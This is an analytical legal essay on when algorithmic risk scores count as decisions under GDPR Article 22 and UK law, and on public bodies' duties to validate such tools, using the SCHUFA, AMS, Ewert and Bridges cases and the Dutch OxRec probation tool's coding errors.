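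An officer may also try to guess the score. Caseworkers in Douglas County made a game of this, and one guessed 8 when the score was 15. If an officer expects the screen to show "high" and wants to avoid writing a justification for an override, she can enter "high" as her first judgement. The record would then show no change, although the tool had influenced both entries. To detect this, the agency could tell officers at the start of some randomly chosen cases that no score will appear, while still calculating one in the background. If their first judgements matched the score less often in those cases than in ordinary ones, the officers had probably been anticipating the tool.

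## When data-protection law treats the score as the decision

To decide whether an official delegated a power, fettered it or rubber-stamped a risk score, a court looks at what the official did with the score. European data-protection law can instead treat the score itself as the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article expressly covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their behaviour. Risk scores are a form of profiling.

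Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. The ban has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation that determines why and how to use the data), EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A public body can seldom use the first exception, since a benefit claim or a parole application isn't a contract, and consent means little from someone who isn't free to refuse. It will usually need legislation that authorises the decision.

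Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a gap. It applies if software refuses a benefit by itself. But if an official sees the same output and clicks "refuse", the public body can say that a person decided, and whoever produced the score can say that it only helped to prepare the decision. Both can say this even if the official would never have gone against the score. *When is a decision automated?* argues that the legal definitions miss the many systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them.

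### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

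The CJEU (2023) held that it could, if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The Court took the three conditions in Article 22 and applied each to the score, not to the lender's refusal:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score did, because it was an automated profile.
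3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

If the refusal had been treated as the decision, the condition about automation might have failed as soon as a bank employee reviewed the application. When the score is treated as the decision instead, her review matters only to the last condition, because she had no part in the calculation. If she often lends to people with low scores, the score has less effect on them.

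The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would let two organisations escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it, a right the Court later explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank generally could not provide it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The officer in the invented parole case, who cannot explain the 52%, is in much the same position as the bank.

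The judgment did not outlaw credit scoring. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a German statute authorised SCHUFA's practice, and they doubted that it did.

### From a bank loan to a job seeker

SCHUFA's customers were private businesses deciding whether to sign contracts, but Article 22 is not limited to private businesses. Two weeks after the judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, applied the article to a public body that had built its own tool.

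The Austrian employment service, the AMS, had planned to require its advisers to use the tool from January 2021. The tool estimated how likely a job seeker was to be in work for a set number of days within a given period, using facts such as age, sex, education, health impairments, caring duties and career history. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. The AMS meant to give most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. An adviser would discuss the result with the job seeker and make the final choice.

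In August 2020 the Austrian data-protection authority banned the tool from the start of 2021 unless the AMS found a proper legal basis for it. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but did not think such guidelines bound the AMS. It also feared that advisers with less time for each consultation would routinely adopt the computer's figure. A lower court lifted the ban that December. It reasoned that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that whether advisers followed their instructions was a separate matter.

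The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. The advisers' power to make the final decision could not settle the case, because the lenders in SCHUFA had that power too. Training and instructions might show that advisers would not rely on the tool alone, but the score could still be decisive in assigning a person to a group. The lower court had not established how advisers would use the score or how much weight they would give to other factors, so it had to hear the case again.

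The judges also distinguished permission to use data from permission to automate a decision. The statute governing the AMS was clear enough to let it process these facts about job seekers to assess their prospects, but it evidently contained no rule authorising an automated decision under Article 22. A public body that is entitled to use every fact in a person's file may therefore still lack the authority to let a score built from those facts decide.

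The argument in SCHUFA about missing information is weaker here, because the AMS designed the tool and could have explained it. The argument about influence still applies, because if the score has in practice already determined the decision, an official's signature at the end does not make it a human decision.

When a score counts as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling, responsibility will often rest with the public body rather than its supplier. Article 22 governs decisions by controllers, and SCHUFA was one because it scored people for its own business. A company that only runs a risk tool on an agency's instructions is normally a processor, meaning it handles data on the controller's behalf. Researchers who only published the formula may never have held the person's data.

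In the parole case, as in SCHUFA, one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it. If the board refused nearly everyone the probation agency labelled "high", the agency's label would look like a decision under the SCHUFA test. But the officer's own conclusion comes between the label and the board's decision, and the board might be relying on that. The GDPR also does not apply when competent authorities use personal data to carry out criminal penalties. A 2016 EU directive contains a similar ban for those authorities, but the Court did not interpret it in SCHUFA.

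### A duty that depends on the customer

Because the test depends on what the recipient does with a score, the same score can count as a decision in one office and as advice in another. Suppose two welfare agencies buy the same fraud scores. One stops payment to everyone who scores above 50%, and the other uses the scores to choose which files to read first. The scorer does the same calculation for both, but only the first agency's practice clearly makes the score an automated decision.

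In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot points out that a scorer must tell people about automated decision-making before it can know how its customers will use the result. He suggests treating all credit scores as decisions, and cites the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes credit agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the lender does with the scores. This would work better as a rule about disclosure than as a reading of Article 22. Disclosure burdens the scorer little when nobody relies on the score. But if every score were a decision, each would also need one of the three exceptions, even if an official read it and ignored it.

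Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) took the opposite approach in a June decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court ordered the credit agency to explain the logic behind the score to him, because a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set this ruling aside because nobody had established that the company took a particular decision about this man based on the score, and the mere possibility was not enough.

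That makes the scorer's duty more predictable, but the person scored may need to know how much the score counted before he can obtain an explanation of it. The evidence is in the records of whoever used the score. A claimant who receives a formal refusal from a welfare agency can at least point to a decision, but he would still have to show that the score played a decisive part in it.

The evidence is easy to find when the decision is fully automatic. In October 2023 an Austrian man applied through an agent for electricity and gas. He received a welcome email and then, within the same minute, a rejection on credit grounds. The energy company had automatically requested his score from the credit agency KSV1870 and appeared to reject anyone with a score of 400 or more, with higher scores meaning greater risk. KSV1870 argued that it had no say in whether the energy company accepted him. The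 Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian authority that had banned the AMS tool, applied SCHUFA and found that KSV1870 had broken Article 22.

The energy company had acted lawfully in turning the man away. It received at least 6,000 applications a month, and if a person spent half an hour checking each one, the work would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time staff. The authority therefore accepted that automation was necessary for entering into a contract. KSV1870, which had scored the man, could not use the same exception because it had no contract with him and was not going to have one, so it had acted unlawfully. Both companies had failed to give him proper information.

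A public body would struggle to use this reasoning. It may have as many applications and even fewer staff, but a heavy workload matters under the contract exception only if there is a contract.

### What the Court took as given

In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing question the factual basis of the SCHUFA ruling. In their experience as practising lawyers, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to decide on the score alone. If lenders comply, the score is one factor among several and falls outside Article 22. Boardman and Lölfing also warn against applying the ruling to every supplier of predictive software, since it covers only scores that weigh heavily in the final decision.

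They are right about the limit, but the Wiesbaden court had made a finding about what lenders did, and a contract shows only what a lender promised. A term forbidding sole reliance on the score is good evidence only if someone checks whether customers keep to it. KSV1870 stated in its privacy notice that the business partner alone made the assessment, but this did not help the company once the timing of the emails showed otherwise. The Dutch assurance that the professional always makes the final choice needs the same kind of check.

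The judgment relied heavily on the finding that low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases". Like the agreement rates in the research on officials, this finding does not show how often the score changed the outcome. The Court did not have to consider this, because the Wiesbaden court had assumed in its question that lenders drew strongly on the score. The Court also did not say how far below "almost all" the rate could fall before the score stopped counting as the decision. Dutch probation staff matched their tool in 78% of cases, and SCHUFA does not settle whether that would be enough.

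### How the AMS case ended

The lower court heard the AMS case again and on 1 September 2025 ruled for the employment service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the controls that persuaded it. Advisers had training in assessing job seekers for themselves, always held a personal interview first, and could see why the tool had chosen a job seeker's group. They could correct the result, and the software could not overwrite their correction. Managers could see how often each adviser changed results and intervene if an adviser accepted them all. A job seeker who disagreed could have the disagreement recorded and complain to an ombudsman.

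On these facts, the court found that advisers had a substantive role and were authorised, or even obliged, to depart from the computed value. These controls are stronger than those around OxRec, the Dutch probation tool. A public body can use them as a list of what to put in place before it tells a court that its officials make the decisions.

The evidence that advisers would behave as intended was weaker. The AMS had run a pilot since late 2018 but never made the tool compulsory, and VOL.AT reports that it had to delete all the data in 2020. The authority pointed to expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendations. The court replied that it saw no sign of this, given the guidelines and the monitoring. That finding is reasonable for a planned system but would be a poor one once the system was in use, because the agency could then withhold the score in some cases and measure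 the difference in advisers' decisions.

According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the data-protection authority could still seek an extraordinary one. The AMS said it would not revive the tool, on which it had spent about €2.5 million. The case shows both the value and the drawback of letting a regulator act early. Judicial review usually begins only after someone has received a bad decision, whereas the authority stopped this tool before advisers had to use it on anyone. But the project had already ended by the time the court lifted the ban.

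### When a person's involvement counts

The AMS advisers had to play a real part in the decision, which regulators call meaningful human involvement. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, human review must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, quotes these guidelines.

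Dutch judges applied this standard to taxi apps. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whom Uber had removed from its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its risk staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another taxi app, they ordered the company to disclose information about its use of drivers' fraud scores. In guidance issued in 2025, the Dutch data-protection authority told organisations to examine the reviewer's knowledge and authority, the time available and the design of the screen. By that standard, the parole officer needs more than the power to type "medium". She also needs to understand why the score is "high" and to have time to find out whether it is wrong.

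The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, found in 2026 that the quality of review can vary from person to person within the same process. Most of the employers it spoke to about automated recruitment thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that these employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers often focused on high scorers and were unlikely to review low scorers' answers.

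In one of the regulator's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everybody, but she reads the green applications first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked to reject each candidate. Designing the tool or setting its weights does not count as human involvement either, because that work happened long before anyone applied.

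The finding covers employers, not public bodies, and does not include an estimate of how common the practice is. But it shows a weakness in any assurance about a whole system. Suppose a parole board spends an hour on each prisoner labelled "low" and two minutes on each one labelled "high". If the groups are equal in size, the board can truthfully report an average of 31 minutes per case. The prisoners it refuses are the ones who need to know whether anyone considered their case, and they received almost none of that time.

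### The British reform

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it was taken with "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

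The larger change is to the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The old Article 22 prohibited these decisions unless an exception applied. Article 22B keeps the restrictions for decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other data, a public body may automate a significant decision if it has an ordinary legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. Article 22C requires the body to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

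Shoosmiths observe that the old ban gave organisations a reason to involve a person before a decision, and that the reform weakens that reason. A council scoring housing applications could now let software issue refusals and have an official review only those that people contest. That may be more honest than having an official routinely reject every application the software flags. But it makes the applicant responsible for starting the only human review, and people who don't understand a refusal, or are too ill or frightened to argue, may never ask for one. A tool that uses disability data would still face the stricter rules.

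A person can object under Article 21 when a public authority processes their data for a task in the public interest, whether or not an official is involved. The authority must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

British and EU law may now treat the same official's work differently. The test under Article 22A is her part in taking the decision, while the test under SCHUFA is how strongly the decision depends on the score. Suppose she reads each file for twenty minutes and has full power to disagree, but follows the score in nearly every case because she trusts it more than herself. Her work looks like meaningful involvement under UK law, but a court in the EU could find that the score played the determining role. The second AMS ruling narrows the difference, since the Austrian court treated the advisers' real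 freedom as evidence that the score was not decisive. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, because the judgment came after Brexit.

British parole decisions, like those in the EU, may fall under the separate rules for law enforcement. Shoosmiths' account of the reform does not cover those rules, so a prison or probation service could not simply adopt the advice given to councils.

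### Proposals to change the EU rule

The European Commission wants to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its proposal would clarify that an organisation may rely on an exception even if a human could have taken the decision. Under this change, the energy company in the KSV1870 case would not have needed to count the staff required to check applications by hand. The change would matter much less for a public body that cannot use the contract exception.

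Member states have resisted the changes to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign network EDRi found that the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop them, and welcomed this. The Council's presidency circulated a revised text in May 2026, and the Council was still reshaping the package in June, according to Barczentewicz (2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. He complained that the Council was leaving more of the interpretation to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. In its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, had expected the Council and the European Parliament to negotiate over the GDPR changes for at least two to three years.

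## The duty to find out whether the tool works

An official can read every page of a file, know that she is free to disagree with the risk score, and still base her decision on an incorrect score. The rules on delegation, fettering, rubber-stamping and automated decisions concern how much she relied on the score. Applying them would not have revealed that software at the Dutch probation organisations was scoring people with the wrong formula. Finding that error required checking the tool. Courts in England and Canada have held public bodies responsible for such checks on three grounds: a general duty to be informed before deciding, a statutory duty to use accurate information, and equality law.

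### Reasonable steps to be informed

In May 1976 the Conservatives won control of Tameside council, near Manchester, and dropped Labour's plan to make the area's grammar schools comprehensive that September. They then had one summer to choose pupils for 240 grammar-school places. The education secretary could overrule a council that was acting unreasonably. He ordered Tameside to return to Labour's plan because he thought the council could not select pupils properly in the time left.

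In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1977), the House of Lords held that the minister's order to the council was invalid. Lord Diplock said the court had to ask whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". The minister had no adequate grounds for concluding that no sensible council would attempt to select pupils for grammar schools as this one planned to.

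An English parole board asks the right question when it asks whether a prisoner is dangerous. If it relies on a score to answer, the relevant information arguably includes how often such scores are correct.

Later judges have kept this duty narrow. In *R (Khatun) v Newham London Borough Council* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that the decision-maker chooses how, and how thoroughly, to inquire, unless the choice is irrational. The High Court applied the same approach in *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), when it rejected an argument by distant relatives of Richard III that the justice secretary should have consulted more widely about where to rebury the king's newly found remains. A court may intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had inquired enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

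A *Tameside* challenge is therefore strongest against a body that made no inquiries at all. If an agency adopts the tool after reading one favourable study from another country, a statistician might call that careless, but a judge could still find it within the range of reasonable choices.

A prisoner whose score was miscalculated has another argument in England. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the Court of Appeal accepted that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if it causes unfairness. The mistake must concern an existing fact that can be objectively verified, the claimant must not be responsible for it, and it must have played a material part in the reasoning. A reported score of 52% seems to meet this test if the tool's formula gives 41%. A score correctly calculated from a poor formula fits the test less well, because experts can disagree about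 how good a formula is. The prisoner in the invented parole case has this second kind of problem, since the university study criticises the model, not the arithmetic.

### Prison tests that nobody had checked on Indigenous prisoners

The Supreme Court of Canada found a stricter duty in a statute. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected to five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual offences. One was the Static-99, an earlier version of the checklist that the Dutch probation organisations use. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that they might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, whose scores could affect their security level and chances of parole.

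Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges held that this duty covers test scores and that the service had broken it. The service had long known of the concern about cultural bias. It had investigated some other tools because of this concern and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no such research on the five tools at issue.

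The two dissenting judges read the statutory duty as requiring the service to record a prisoner's score correctly, but not to prove that the test is valid. This fits the ordinary idea of an accurate file. But the service used these scores to predict behaviour, and a correctly recorded score is of little use if it doesn't predict anything.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms because he had not shown that using the tools was arbitrary, or that they actually overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. He could prove that nobody had checked for bias, which helped him on another claim, but the missing research was also part of the reason he couldn't prove bias itself. A duty to investigate is valuable because it falls on the body that has the records, whereas a claim of discrimination usually requires the prisoner to produce evidence that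 he cannot collect.

The Court declared only that the service had broken the statute. It did not ban the tools or overturn any decision about Ewert. To keep using the tools, the service had to at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and it might have to change or abandon them depending on the results.

### A police force and its supplier's secret

*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) concerned facial recognition rather than risk scores. Software compared the faces of people passing cameras in public places with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued the force. He argued, among other things, that it had broken the equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

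The Court of Appeal agreed. There was reason to think that such software can make more mistakes with some groups than with others, yet the force had neither tested this product for that problem nor had anyone independent test it. The supplier had refused to disclose details of the software's training data. The judges understood its commercial reasons for refusing, but held that the force still had to fulfil its duty and could not pass that duty to anyone else.

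The force gave two answers that are also relevant to risk scores. The first was that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The court considered this an important safeguard but not a substitute for checking the software, since people also make mistakes in recognising faces. The second was that the force had figures on the sex and ethnicity of the people who had triggered alerts. These figures couldn't show whether the software treated groups equally, because the system deleted the faces of everyone else almost immediately. If software wrongly flags ten men and ten women, it has treated them equally only if it scanned similar numbers of each. The same problem arises with a risk tool when a public body keeps records only of the people the tool labelled "high".

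As in *Ewert*, the public body lost because it had not checked whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was. The equality duty is narrower than the *Tameside* duty because it concerns differences between groups, so a public body could meet it with a tool that works equally badly for everyone.

### What the Dutch organisations checked

These rulings do not bind Dutch public bodies. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act imposes a duty similar to the one in *Tameside*. An authority must gather the necessary knowledge before deciding and, if it relies on an adviser's investigation, satisfy itself that the adviser was careful. But those rules do not cover the prosecution of offences or the enforcement of sentences, the areas in which probation staff used OxRec. The English and Canadian cases are still a useful test for OxRec, since the probation organisations had done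 more checking than either the Welsh police or the Canadian prison service.

Before adopting the tool in 2018, they asked its developers to validate it on Dutch records. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) followed 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 people on probation for two years. Of the Dutch prisoners, 44% committed a new offence, compared with 59% in the original Swedish group, so the Swedish formula predicted far too many offences. The developers lowered the baseline and shrank all the weights by a common factor, after which the predicted and actual totals matched. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the developers tested the adjusted formula on the same records they had used to adjust it.

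The study also shows how accurate a "high" label was when the formula worked as intended. Of the prisoners who scored 50% or more for general reoffending, 60% reoffended within two years. Only half of all those who reoffended had received the label.

A careful reader would have found several warnings in the paper. Some of the Dutch records were only stand-ins for the original facts, such as a note that someone was "drinking a lot" in place of a diagnosed alcohol disorder. Fazel and colleagues advised using more precise definitions in future and called for a further validation on newly assessed people. They also reported that the 50% threshold was not useful for people outside prison, because very few of them had a predicted risk that high.

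The probation organisations nevertheless kept definitions that differed from the Swedish ones and used the same thresholds for everyone. According to the 2019 paper, a further validation was under way. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectorate's report, found that the organisations did not revalidate the tool periodically and had no plans to at the time of the inspection. The Algorithm Register stated in February 2026 that the validation was being repeated.

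The Dutch version's assumption that nobody has a severe mental illness came from this study, because the researchers had no data on such illnesses. The assumption hardly affects a test of the whole group, since only 3% of the Swedish prisoners had such an illness and adjusting the baseline corrects for the difference. In daily use, however, it lowered the score of every person with a psychosis. According to the Inspectorate, the developers should have re-estimated all the weights after dropping a question, because the weights depend on one another. The developers chose not to because they were validating an existing tool, not building a new one. Each position is reasonable for its purpose, but the probation organisations needed a tool for individuals.

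### Seven years with the wrong formulas

The validation tested the published formula and not the program that probation staff would use. When the Inspectorate examined the program's code in 2025, it found three faults that had been there since 2018:

- The program had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everybody else. This made suspects and people on probation look more dangerous, and prisoners less so.
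- It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner.
- For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512, although the published weight was 0.571.

The first two faults cancelled each other out for some people. The program counted a man who had served three months as a non-prisoner, but because of the swap it then used the prisoners' formula for him, which was the right one. In the Dutch validation, 76% of the prisoners had served less than six months. A tester who tried the program on a typical short-term prisoner without a drug problem could therefore have got the same answer as the published Dutch formula and concluded that the program worked correctly. A second test, on a suspect who had never been in prison, would have revealed the swap.

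The size of each error follows from the formula. OxRec is a Cox proportional-hazards model. A hazard is the rate at which people reoffend at a given moment, and in a model of this type each answer multiplies that rate by a fixed amount. The program adds up the weights for a person's answers, turns the total into a multiplier, and applies the multiplier to a baseline. For a prisoner's risk of any new offence within two years, the Dutch formula is:

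risk = 1 − 0.4450^m, where m = exp(0.8604 × total)

The number 0.4450 means that the model predicts 44.5% of prisoners with a total of zero will stay out of trouble for two years. The exponential function, exp, turns the sum of the weights into a multiplier. The total includes a small fixed allowance for the missing question about migration background. For non-prisoners, the two numbers are 0.5612 and 0.7741.

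For the same answers, the prisoners' formula can give 52% where the other gives about 41%, leaving aside the length of imprisonment, which only the prisoners' formula uses. With the formulas swapped, a suspect who should have been rated "medium, 41%" was rated "high, 52%", and a long-term prisoner with the same answers was rated "medium" instead of "high".

The wrong drug weight did much less harm. It was too low by 0.059, or 0.051 after multiplying by 0.8604, which reduces a drug user's hazard by about 5%. A prisoner whose correct risk is 52% has a 48% chance of staying out of trouble. With the lower hazard, that chance becomes 0.48 to the power of 0.95, or 49.8%, so his risk falls to 50.2% and he is still "high". A prisoner with a correct risk of 51% falls to 49.2% and becomes "medium". By itself, the error could move a prisoner out of the top band only if his correct risk was between 50%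 and about 51.8%.

The tools for sexual offences had the opposite problem. The Inspectorate found no errors in the code for the Static-99R and two related checklists, the STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, although the software did not calculate the combined score that their manuals require. But it found no evidence that anyone had validated the STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on a Dutch population. Staff used the STABLE-2007 about 1,100 times a year. Other researchers had tested the Static-99R on Dutch men using data from 1995 to 2002, and it ranked the men by risk reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.74. The researchers had not checked its calibration, so nobody knew whether the men it labelled "high" reoffended at the expected rate. A public body needs to know both that a model predicts well in its own population and that its software calculates the model correctly, because a good result on one check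 is not evidence of a good result on the other.

### What the 21% measures

To estimate the combined effect of the faults, the inspectors generated every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each set, they compared the risk band from the Dutch software with the band from the full model, which includes the two questions that the Dutch version leaves out.

| Risk band from the Dutch software | Any new offence | Violent offence |
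|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software therefore assigned the wrong band to about 21% of the combinations. It understated the risk in three quarters of them, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overstated it in the rest, by an average of 6.2. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The results were better for violent reoffending because the two swapped formulas differ less for it.

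The 21% is a share of possible combinations of characteristics, although many, including the Inspectorate, have repeated it as a share of cases. A rare combination, such as a wealthy woman of 70 who misuses drugs and has served two years, counts as much as a common one, such as an unemployed man of 25. Staff ran OxRec about 43,500 times a year, and 21% of that is roughly 9,000, but the number of people who received a wrong band could be considerably higher or lower. The 21% also combines the effects of the coding faults with those of leaving out migration background, which the organisations did to avoid discrimination.

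Even so, errors of this size make some of the staff training look reckless. Officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. They also heard that if OxRec gave a rating of "low" and they thought "medium", they could check whether the percentage was only one or two points below the next band and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. This advice assumes that a difference of one or two points is meaningful, but the software's average error was about five points.

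The coin-toss comparison also discouraged officers from trusting their surprise at a strange score, the one thing that might have exposed the fault. The five probation workers the Inspectorate interviewed differed on how much OxRec affected them. Some said that it counted as much as their own assessment, or could settle a doubtful case. Others stressed that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the score.

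### What the inspectors and the ministry left open

The Inspectorate assessed how the organisations used OxRec, but not the tool's scientific quality. It did not examine how far the wrong scores had changed probation staff's advice, or how prosecutors and judges had weighed that advice. It found references to OxRec in 97 published judgments, all concerning general reoffending, but did not recalculate the scores in them. Although the software was wrong for seven years, the Inspectorate therefore cannot say whether any particular person spent too long in prison or was released too soon.

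In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's reply to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (February 2026), the state secretary expressed regret and announced that the probation organisations had paused OxRec on 12 February. They would continue to assess the risk of reoffending without it, using safeguards such as review by a second colleague. They had repaired the swapped formulas the previous autumn and would verify all the software before using the tool again. The state secretary promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

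He also wrote that nobody could establish afterwards whether the faults had led to different advice, because advice always rests on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. This is true, but it doesn't prevent anyone from recalculating the scores. The Inspectorate noted that the organisations could have used the data they had collected since 2018 to retrain the model, so they presumably still hold many of the answers. Running those answers through the correct formula would show whose band was wrong. The organisations could then look at those people's files again, starting with anyone whose score was too high and who is still in prison or under supervision. They would not learn what an officer would have written in 2021 given the correct score, but they could find out whether her advice is still justified.

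Without such a review, official reassurances carry little weight, because one would expect officials to report no harm if nobody had looked for it. The Dutch government answered no when asked whether there were concrete cases of people demonstrably punished too heavily because of algorithmic estimates, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), a set of written answers to the lower house.

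Jessica Westerik, director of Reclassering Nederland, the largest of the three organisations, was more candid. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that she could not rule out that people had been released too early or given longer sentences because of the system, though she thought it very unlikely. That may be true for any one person, but if the faults changed the outcome in only one assessment in a thousand, they would still affect more than 40 people a year.

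### A warning in 2020

The probation organisations were publicly warned about OxRec long before the inspection. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht, reviewed the research behind the tool. He concluded that anyone who used it had to accept wide margins of error, and that it might disadvantage people of certain origins. In Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, he says nobody knew whether the model involved ethnic profiling, so it could not be ruled out. He recommended suspending its use.

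His main concern was the score for a person's neighbourhood. Even after the organisations removed migration background, the neighbourhood could serve as a proxy for it, because the two tend to go together. The organisations answered that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity. The minister responsible told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status. Neither the organisations nor the minister explained why the score could not also select people by migration background.

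The organisations also argued that the neighbourhood score hardly mattered, since it changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The Inspectorate reasoned that a score with such a small effect probably doesn't make the tool substantially better. Under the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a body may use a likely proxy for race or nationality only if, among other things, it demonstrates such an improvement. The Inspectorate applied the same standards to income, whose effect nobody had measured, and concluded that the Dutch constitution's ban on discrimination prohibited the tool in its current form.

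The state secretary has not accepted that conclusion. The organisations are to investigate the use of neighbourhood and income, and will remove them only if they lead to unjustified distinctions. Removing them may make the tool's predictions less accurate, since both are statistically associated with reoffending. But the organisations could have measured that effect at any time after 2020 by comparing the tool's accuracy with and without the two questions. Westerik said that they had taken the warning very seriously, and that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. That evidence concerns whether the two facts help to predict reoffending, while Van Dijck's question was whom they put at a disadvantage.

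The reasoning in *Ewert* would have put the organisations in a weak position from 2020 onwards because, like the Canadian prison service, they knew of a specific and credible concern and did no research into it. The reasoning in *Bridges* would have required them, as public bodies, to ask about possible discrimination even without a warning. In both cases, the court found against the public body without proof that the tool discriminated.

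The obvious way to answer Van Dijck's warning was to recalculate the scores for real Dutch cases and compare the results for different groups. Someone doing that carefully would probably have noticed that the recalculated scores did not match the ones on file. The warning alone would not have led anyone directly to the swapped formulas, because Van Dijck had studied the published research, in which the formulas were correct.

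### Who could have found the fault

The probation organisations' own software staff had the best opportunity to find the faults. They had the code, the design documents and the published formulas, and no supplier kept information secret from them, as one had from the police in *Bridges*. The Inspectorate found that they did not have enough software tests to detect the faults. A basic test would have been to invent a few dozen people, work out each one's risk by hand and compare it with the score on the screen.

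Managers could have found the swap without reading any code. The validation had shown that very few people outside prison should reach 50%, so if the software was labelling a noticeable share of suspects "high", a count would have revealed it. Overrides might also have pointed to the fault. Officers overrode OxRec in 22% of assessments, about 9,600 times a year, and had to give reasons each time. If they were regularly lowering its estimates for suspects and raising them for long-term prisoners, managers could have seen the pattern across cases. An individual officer could not, because she knew only her own cases.

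The developers knew the formula best and could have recognised wrong results at a glance, but only if somebody had sent them the results. They could have made the check easier by publishing example cases with the correct answers for the Dutch version.

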